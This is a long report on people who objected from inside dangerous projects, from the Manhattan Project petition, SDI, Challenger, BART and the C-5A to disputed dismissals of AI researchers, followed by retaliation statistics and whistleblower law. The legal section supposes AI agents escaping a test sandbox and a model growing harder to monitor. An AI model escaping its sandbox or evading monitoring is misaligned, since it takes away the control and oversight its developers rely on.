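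The final version of Szilard's petition, dated 17 July, has 70 signatures from Chicago. Twenty of the signers were research assistants, junior chemists or junior physicists. Only two of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report signed this version, and one was Szilard. Gest, who signed at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, later searched the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signers on three petitions: 67 in Chicago, at least 67 at Oak Ridge, and 18 on a petition dated 13 July. Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it there by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

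Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. According to Gest's reconstruction, Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. It reached the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Truman was still abroad, an assistant put the petition in a secret file, and the president never saw it.

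The petition's message also changed on its way to Groves. Nichols told him that the scientists' papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". He cited a poll of Chicago scientists in which the most popular answer, chosen by 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Including those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, 72% wanted a demonstration before full use.

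Ralph Bard's case suggests that the petition did not fail only because Groves blocked it. As Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee that advised on the bomb, Bard had the access that the petitioners lacked. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) urged the government on 27 June to warn Japan two or three days before using the bomb. He resigned, obtained a meeting with Truman, and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman replied that he had considered the question carefully, and nothing changed. Szilard doubted that the petition would affect events and mainly wanted the scientists to go on record.

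The Army kept even that record secret until 1958. Groves also looked for evidence to use against Szilard and asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed classified information to the British. Groves found nothing, and Szilard's fame gave him some protection, though the junior signers had less. The Army listed them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project, which suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. The museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work, some because they couldn't get a security clearance and others because they didn't want to.

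### "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. Critics of the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called it "Star Wars". In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut argued that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

The computer scientist David Parnas objected from inside the programme. In 1985 he joined a panel of about ten people who were studying how computers could direct the defence, and he resigned on 28 June. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published the essays he had submitted with his resignation. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

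1. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would choose what both looked like and could change them on the day of the attack.
2. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
3. The war would be over before programmers could correct any errors.
4. So nobody could ever be confident that the system would work, however talented its programmers were.

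Parnas had no authority over SDI, and his leverage came from his credibility. He had worked on military software for years and did not oppose weapons research in general, so officials couldn't easily dismiss him as a peace activist. He gave up a post that paid $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, but he kept his professorship in Canada. Two years later, in the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas said he had resigned expecting to lose all his military contracts immediately and was surprised that he did not.

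The panel continued without Parnas. In December, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be available in several years. But it also called managing the battle the "paramount" problem of strategic defence and recommended a design whose parts depended less on one another. The panel did not expect early versions to be anything like a perfect shield. It mostly asked whether engineers could build something useful, while Parnas asked whether anyone could trust it. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) reviewed a public debate between Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, and judged that Seitz had not refuted the argument about testing.

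Academics outside the programme organised a boycott. Their pledge, reprinted by the American Physical Society (APS), committed signers not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Their leverage was partly their labour and partly their universities' prestige, which they thought SDI's supporters wanted to use to persuade Congress.

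Most signers risked only a grant that they might not have received anyway. But they still took some risk, because Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defence, had told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who publicly rejected his department's aims, even for basic research. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories were in a much weaker position. They usually couldn't choose who paid for their work, so for some of them the pledge would have meant promising to resign. They wrote a letter to Congress instead. People with similar opinions thus chose different forms of dissent depending on how much each form put them at risk.

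The boycott had little effect on the supply of researchers. The SDI office told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*) that it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research early in 1986 and could afford to fund only 10% of them. With ten applicants for every grant, a professor who refused one was easy to replace. SDI's chief scientist added that most signers worked in irrelevant fields. If so, most signers had little SDI funding to lose, and refusing it gave them little leverage.

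Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the concern about the programme's goals but warned against restraining research and pressuring colleagues. The pledge also went further than most physicists wanted. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

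Congress gave SDI less money than the administration requested, and the government never deployed the shield that Reagan had described. The boycott may have contributed, but so may the technical difficulties, the budget deficit and the end of the Cold War.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where seals failed to hold back burning gas. The seals included rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold.

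Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters. He inspected the booster parts from the January 1985 launch, the coldest up to then, and saw that a lot of hot gas had leaked past a seal. That July he sent a warning to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. The forecast for the night before the Challenger launch was 18°F (−8°C). In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recounts how the engineers spent that day persuading their managers not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Lund agreed, and Thiokol recommended against launching. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site in Florida, shared the engineers' concern.

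NASA expected Thiokol to approve the launch in writing, which in principle gave the company great leverage, but its managers controlled that leverage. On a conference call that evening, NASA officials attacked the engineers' data as inconclusive. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund reversed his recommendation. The Online Ethics Center attributes the reversal to pressure from both NASA and Thiokol's management. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly says the decision became unethical during the managers' private discussion. McDonald refused to sign the approval, so his superior signed it.

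The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that the engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody can check that judgement, but it makes Challenger the case in which one more message had the best chance of saving lives. The managers on the call had a duty to send it, since passing on such concerns was part of their job. It would have been harder for Boisjoly, who was in Utah and had only a few hours to find someone senior enough and persuade them to listen to him over his own company's managers.

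The commission largely blamed managers who knew of the danger and failed to report it. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, notes that this reading has dominated discussion of the accident. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, mostly by following their own rules. The commission's report partly supports her view, describing how NASA and Thiokol eventually treated the faulty joint as an acceptable risk. If Vaughan is right, an objection would have had the most leverage years earlier, before successful flights had made the damage seem tolerable and when objecting did not require stopping an imminent launch.

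Boisjoly and McDonald worked for Thiokol, which depended on NASA's business, so objecting put their careers at risk before and after the accident. At a closed session on 10 February, McDonald stood up and told the Presidential Commission about the argument over temperature. Thiokol told Congress that it took pride in the candour of the employees who testified, but it had moved both men away from their previous work. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, whom some colleagues shunned, went on medical leave within months and never returned.

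Their testimony helped establish why the shuttle had flown, though it came too late to save the crew. NASA did not launch another shuttle until September 1988, with a redesigned joint.

### The BART engineers

BART, the rapid transit system of the San Francisco Bay Area, was designed to let computers drive its trains. Three of its employees, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought the control system that Westinghouse was building had not been tested enough and could be dangerous. They had little leverage, and although they raised their concerns with managers for many months, the managers trusted Westinghouse to deliver a working system, as its contract required.

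Late in 1971 the three took their case and an outside engineer's assessment to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Helix raised the case with the board and the press. Unlike Szilard's objection, theirs reached the people with the power to decide. The board backed the managers by a large majority in February 1972, and BART dismissed the engineers in March.

They had tried to reduce their risk by staying anonymous. They left one memo unsigned and denied involvement when managers asked who was talking to the board. BART later accused them of insubordination and of lying to their superiors, and the second charge was true. They sued for $875,000 but settled for $75,000 before legal fees, partly because their denials would have looked bad in court. All three were out of work for months.

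On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station and injured several people. The immediate cause was a faulty electronic component that made the train speed up when it should have slowed down. The engineers had not predicted that fault, but the accident supported their broader complaint that nobody had tested the system properly. State regulators then kept BART from running trains as close together as planned until it added safeguards.

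The IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, filed a brief arguing in the lawsuit that engineers have a professional duty to protect the public, and it gave the three an award in 1978. This support came years after they had lost their jobs.

### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost expert at the US Air Force, exposed a financial danger in its purchase of a giant transport plane, the C-5A, from Lockheed. On 13 November 1968, Senator William Proxmire asked him at a congressional hearing whether the plane would cost about $2 billion more than planned. Fitzgerald answered that the figure could be approximately right.

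He had more leverage than most objectors. He knew the numbers from his job, and at the hearing he was speaking to the people who controlled the Air Force's budget. He would also have found it hard to stay silent without misleading Congress. He might have expected to be fairly safe, because he was a civil servant with legal protection against arbitrary dismissal.

Within two weeks the Air Force told Fitzgerald that his job protection had been a computer error. It took him off the big weapons projects, gave him trivial assignments such as reviewing the costs of bowling alleys in Thailand, and then abolished his post. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) quotes a White House aide who said that "loyalty is the name of the game" and gave Fitzgerald low marks for it, while conceding that he was a first-rate cost expert.

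The Air Force described Fitzgerald's removal as an economy measure. In 1973 a Civil Service Commission examiner rejected this explanation and ordered the Air Force to take him back, finding that it had removed him for personal reasons. But the examiner did not find that it had retaliated for his testimony. Retaliation can be very hard to prove, even when an employee wins. Fitzgerald regained duties like his old ones only in 1982, after another legal settlement. That year the Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue former president Richard Nixon for damages, because presidents are immune from such suits over their official acts.

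The Air Force bought 81 of the planes, about two-thirds of the number it had planned. The rising cost was an important reason. Fitzgerald had helped to make it public, but Congress might well have discovered it without him.

### The five cases compared

| Objector | Leverage | Personal risk | What it cost them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Very low | Accusation of spying | His papers and his place in the field | The project continued |
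| Szilard and co-signers | Low, through intermediaries | Career and clearance | An investigation; for some, probably a clearance | Truman never saw the petition |
| Bard | High | Low, as he was resigning | Little | Truman listened but did not change course |
| Parnas | Moderate, through reputation | Military contracts | His panel fees | The panel disagreed with him |
| SDI boycotters | Low individually | Possible grants | Usually little | SDI continued, with smaller budgets than requested |
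| Boisjoly and McDonald | Moderate, through their managers | Career | Boisjoly's career at Thiokol; a temporary demotion for McDonald | The launch went ahead; NASA later fixed the joint |
| BART engineers | Low | Their jobs | Their jobs and months of pay | The board backed management; regulators later required safeguards |
| Fitzgerald | Fairly high, through Congress | A protected job | More than a decade of disputes | The overrun became public; the Air Force bought fewer planes |

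The people with the most leverage mostly did not object. Oppenheimer's panel disagreed with the objectors, Lund objected and then gave way, and the most senior NASA officials didn't know there was anything to object to. These cases are very different, and the panel's may not have been a failure at all. The proposal about leverage and personal risk is about what people ought to do, so it can still be right even though powerful people seldom do it. But an organisation that relies on them to speak up needs to make sure they hear bad news and can act on it without being overruled by the people who want to go ahead.

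Outsiders with secure jobs objected more freely when they knew enough. The clearest evidence is the boycott of SDI, in which professors pledged to refuse the money while laboratory staff with similar views chose to send a letter, which was safer. But the professors knew about SDI because Reagan had announced it on television. Professors without a security clearance could not have signed Szilard's petition, because the atomic bomb was still secret, and the public learned of the dispute over Challenger's seals only after the crew had died.

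None of the objections stopped the decision it was aimed at. Several affected what came later, such as the redesign of the shuttle's joint and the safeguards at BART. Timing was part of the problem, since Szilard's petition and the Thiokol engineers' warning both came when the decisions were almost final. Another part was that some objections were kept from the people in charge, but Bard and the BART engineers did reach those people and still failed.

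Five famous cases can't show how often dissent works. People remember Boisjoly because the shuttle exploded. If Thiokol had held firm and NASA had waited for warmer weather, hardly anyone would know his name. If managers heeded 90 of every 100 sound warnings, the disasters that make objectors famous would come from the other ten, and a list of famous objectors would still make dissent look almost hopeless. The list also leaves out people who raised false alarms, and those who objected and suffered without an accident to vindicate them. Much of the evidence comes from the objectors themselves, who had reasons to remember their own conduct favourably.

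AI companies also differ from these projects in ways that affect both leverage and personal risk. The Manhattan Project had one employer and wartime secrecy laws, whereas an AI researcher who leaves one company can often join another and is usually bound more by contracts than by laws on military secrets. This makes leaving less risky, but it may also make leaving less effective, because persuading one company to stop does not stop its rivals. No chief executive can decide for the whole AI industry as Truman could for the American bomb programme. But AI companies test and release models continually, so an objector who fails to stop one test may still influence the next. Private executives also have a weaker claim than an elected president to decide what risks the public should bear.

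Rotblat's situation has a fairly direct parallel in AI. Many scientists joined the bomb project to beat Germany and stayed after that race was over. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, compares AI staff with Rotblat and the petitioners. He argues that anyone racing to build a dangerous technology should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. An employee who joined a frontier company to keep a less careful rival from winning could decide beforehand what evidence would show that the rival is far behind or that their own company has become just as careless.

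## What objecting costs AI staff, and what protection reduces the cost

People who have decided in advance what evidence would make them object also need to know what they are likely to lose by objecting. No AI company publishes figures on what happens to its dissenters, so the best ones come from other industries.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

The retaliation rate of 57–67% comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and are mostly American. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports and filling in 58 fields. The rate is a range because 17 of the 30 people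 clearly suffered retaliation and the evidence on another three was unclear.

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37% of cases), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), so most whistleblowers kept their jobs even in this sample of famous disputes. At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases, made little or no difference in 23–40%, and helped it in 17–30%.

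In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the frauds mostly by going through shareholder lawsuits. Employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), although exposing fraud is much closer to the job of the last two. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties.

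Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of the others.

Neither study explains who suffers most. The best source on that is probably *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Personal traits and circumstances were much better predictors of whether people said they would report wrongdoing than of whether they did. Retaliation depended more on the workplace than on the person. Whistleblowers with supportive supervisors suffered less, and those who went outside the organisation suffered more. The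 correlation with going outside is hard to interpret because people often do so after their managers have already retaliated.

### How selection distorts the figures

Fame skews estimates of retaliation rates as well as success rates, because whistleblowers who are fired are more likely to make the news. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and 100 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 10%. If newspapers cover one in five of those 100 but only one in fifty of the other 900, they will mention 20 people who suffered retaliation and 18 who didn't. Anyone who samples from those reports will find a retaliation rate of about 53%.

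Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports had some effect. It is also so small that, even without those biases, the true rate on those lists could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The 82% figure also comes from a selective group, employees whose names became public, and it relies on what they alleged.

Surveys of whole workforces avoid the bias toward famous cases, but their results depend heavily on how they define retaliation. In a 2010 US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, which surveys American workers in general, found retaliation rates of 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have risen that much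 in three years, so some of the increase probably comes from how the survey measured it.

Selection bias can also make objecting look safer than it is. People who expect to be ruined mostly stay silent, so those who speak disproportionately have savings, allies or another job to go to. The retaliation rate among them could understate the risk to an engineer who has none of these. The figures are good evidence that retaliation is common, but a particular researcher at a frontier company can't use them to work out whether their own risk is 10% or 60%.

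### Timnit Gebru and Google

There is much less evidence about AI staff, and almost every case is disputed. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's standard for publication.

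Gebru replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google refused she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. Google told her that it accepted her resignation immediately and that her message to the list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her. Most people would find this closer to a dismissal than a resignation, because she had offered to leave later, and only if her conditions were refused.

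Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching old messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company. Whether or not that was true, colleagues who saw both leaders go would have concluded that it was risky to object or to support someone who did. Within a year, Gebru founded a research institute with money from charitable foundations.

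### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Vested equity is shares (or similar rights) that an employee has already earned, so this was a threat to take back past pay.

Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

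Kelsey Piper reported the agreements in Vox that May. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents containing such provisions, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity and later signed the "Right to Warn" letter.

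In the end he lost nothing by refusing, but he couldn't have known that at the time. OpenAI's documents had given him good reason to expect a very large loss. The agreements also show how a company can keep former staff quiet without any retaliation that a survey could record, if everyone signs.

### Dismissals after protests

Google and Microsoft have fired employees who protested against the companies' contracts with Israel. In April 2024, Google staff held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days and about 20 more soon afterwards. It said each of them had taken part in disrupting the workplace, but the organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

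In April 2025 two Microsoft employees interrupted the company's 50th anniversary celebrations. Microsoft dismissed one and made the other, who had already resigned, leave early. In August it dismissed four more after protesters camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month later Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The protests may have helped, but it is hard to know how much.

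These employees objected to how customers used the technology, not to the safety of the models, but their cases show how much the form of an objection affects the risk to the person making it. An employer that fires someone for occupying an office can cite a rule that applies whatever the occupier believes. That makes it less likely that the firing was retaliation, and harder to prove if it was. So someone who can make the same objection by letter has a good reason to try that first, though the organisers would reply that Google had ignored years of letters and petitions.

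### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers this autumn, none of whom had taken part in an occupation. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow what the models are doing and why. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

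The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, with an account of each case:

- Korbak, they wrote, followed OpenAI's policies as they stood at a time when the company was still developing its rules for the investigation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing.
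- Balesni kept board members, executives and his own managers informed of his work with other companies, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. It didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

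They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's newest models to the press. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its denial that the decisions were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors inside the company. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with such auditors. Chan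 also quotes the company as saying it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The two accounts conflict most directly over Korbak. He says his contact with METR was the only reason he was given, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the company did not answer directly when a reporter asked which policies they had broken. It found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked either account.

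All three had called publicly for slower development or raised safety concerns in September, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the company plainly didn't fire them all. Holding that opinion can't have been enough to get someone fired. OpenAI may have wanted less contact between its staff and outside evaluators, which would fit Korbak and Balesni fairly well but Wang hardly at all. The three may also have broken a real rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than against others. The most useful evidence would be the text of the rule, the date it took effect, and what happened to other employees who did the same things. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing this evidence, but without it an outsider can't tell whether the firings were retaliation.

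It is often hard to tell whether a company punished an employee for objecting or for misconduct. Google accused Mitchell of mishandling documents. When OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, it accused him of leaking, and he said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI also fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Anyone who gathers evidence of a danger has to handle confidential information, so an employer that wants a respectable reason to dismiss them can often find one. Equally, an employee who really was careless with secrets can claim to have been punished for caring about safety.

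Remaining staff must judge the risk without knowing which of these happened. If they can't tell what conduct was forbidden, they will sensibly avoid anything that resembles it, including the conversations with evaluators that OpenAI says it wants. The letter asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would reduce the personal risk to remaining staff even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three who left.

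### Who stands to lose what

The risk of objecting has several parts, which fall on different people.

*Pay and equity.* A dismissed employee loses their salary and any unvested equity. Suppose a researcher receives a $4 million equity grant that vests evenly over four years. If the company fires the researcher after one year, they lose $3 million, while a colleague whose identical grant has fully vested loses none of it. Recent recruits therefore lose the most, at least as a share of what they have. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so a former employee may depend on its goodwill for years.

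*Immigration status.* Foreign engineers on H-1B visas, the usual US work visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Many are also waiting for permanent residence, and a new employer may have to restart part of that process. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some of them will have become citizens since, but a large part of the workforce probably still risks losing the right to stay in the country along with the job, a risk American-born managers don't face.

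Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue them for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect someone who reveals the same secret to a journalist. The legal risk is greatest for people who copy files and for those who couldn't afford a lawyer even if they were sure to win.

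*Future employment.* Only a few companies train frontier models, and their managers tend to know one another. The people best known for objecting have mostly done well. Gebru runs an institute, Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. But they were already prominent or became so through their disputes, and nobody has tracked what happened to the dozens of engineers Google fired in 2024. A junior specialist whose skills are useful to only four or five employers probably has the most to fear from a bad reference.

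An engineer hired last year on a work visa could face all four at once, while a chief scientist with fully vested shares, citizenship and a private lawyer mainly risks losing a job.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, and no federal statute specifically covers AI companies. California's SB 53, the first state law aimed at them, took effect in January 2026. It forbids companies that train frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal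 reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts had included contractors. An engineer who notices a warning sign during a training run, as happened at OpenAI in May, may well not be covered.

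The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in support of the proposal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to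 protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, though he could refuse.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff. It generally requires the employer to prove that a punishment had nothing to do with the report. Whistleblowers may go to the public if the authorities fail to act within a set period, or if the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it works through the national laws of member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco can't count on it, even if the company sells its models in Europe.

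| Rule | Who it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | No | Government, or a suitable person in the company |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier company staff responsible for safety risks | Only a catastrophic one | The same |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | A supervisor or a public body |
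| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | AI employees, and contractors in the defence bill version | Yes, if substantial and specific | Government, or someone in the company |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers in a broad sense | No, but the Act makes some dangers unlawful | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |

### When a danger breaks no law

Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that agents could get out of the test sandbox, and had told a government official. No law forbade the company to run tests in a sandbox that agents could escape. Sayidali and colleagues use nearly this example and conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected the employee. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk, which means one that meets a threshold of more than 50 casualties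 or $1 billion in damage. The actual break-in fell far short of that, so a cautious lawyer would probably have told the employee not to rely on SB 53.

This gap matters more in AI than in most industries, because legislators haven't yet decided what AI companies may do. An accountant who finds false entries can usually name the statute they violate, but a researcher who finds that a model has become harder to monitor can't, even if that discovery is more dangerous. The "substantial and specific" standard, which has applied to federal government employees for decades, would close much of the gap. Its drawback is that a company would have to keep employing people who reported it to the government over a judgement that most of their colleagues thought was wrong. The bill limits this problem by requiring that the belief be reasonable, but doesn't remove it.

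The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a failure to do that as a breach of the law. How well this works depends on how strictly regulators interpret the duty.

Rewards can't help staff who object to work that is unsafe but legal. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, at least the 10–30% that American financial regulators pay, but there is no fine if nobody has broken a law. Their suggestion of offering visas to foreign whistleblowers would help more in these cases, provided the visa didn't depend on proving an offence.

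Even the federal bill would leave another gap, because the American rules in the table protect reports to governments and to people inside the company but not to outside evaluators. If Korbak's account is right, he lost his job over conversations with one such evaluator, METR, a private nonprofit that OpenAI itself had brought in. As companies give evaluators more access, more employees will be in this position.

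### How much a legal right is worth

Even a good law compensates people late and only if they win. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies. Department of Labor investigators, who handled complaints first, ruled for only 3.6% of the whistleblowers, and judges ruled for 6.5% of those who appealed. Some claims must have been weak, but Moberly found that officials often read the law narrowly and rejected people on questions such as whether it covered them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also send complaints to the Department of Labor first.

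The imaginary engineer on a work visa stood to lose 100 points by objecting publicly. If winning a case would restore 80 of them and the engineer has a one in four chance of winning, the law reduces the expected loss only from 100 to 80, before counting legal fees and two or three years of worry. Such a law probably helps mainly by making companies more reluctant to retaliate, an effect that win rates don't measure.

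Company policies are quicker to change than laws. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. In its safety policy that year, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. These promises have some value because employees can quote them and journalists can ask about them, but the company usually decides whether it has kept them. OpenAI and the three researchers agree that nobody should be fired for raising concerns, but the policy can't settle whether that happened.

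A company that wanted its promise to be believed could put its reasons for a dismissal in writing and let an arbitrator whom both sides accept review the evidence in confidence. Until the arbitrator decides, it could let safety staff's equity keep vesting and continue to sponsor their visas where the law allows. These protections would cost a frontier company very little compared with what it pays its researchers, and they would most help junior and foreign employees, who have the most to lose.

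## How open letters by AI employees pool leverage and spread risk

Employees who can't count on their company for protection can get some from one another by signing an open letter. Each signature lowers the risk for the next signer and, up to a point, makes the letter harder to ignore. But a letter can fail to attract signatures even when most of the staff agree with it.

### Why a letter spreads or stalls

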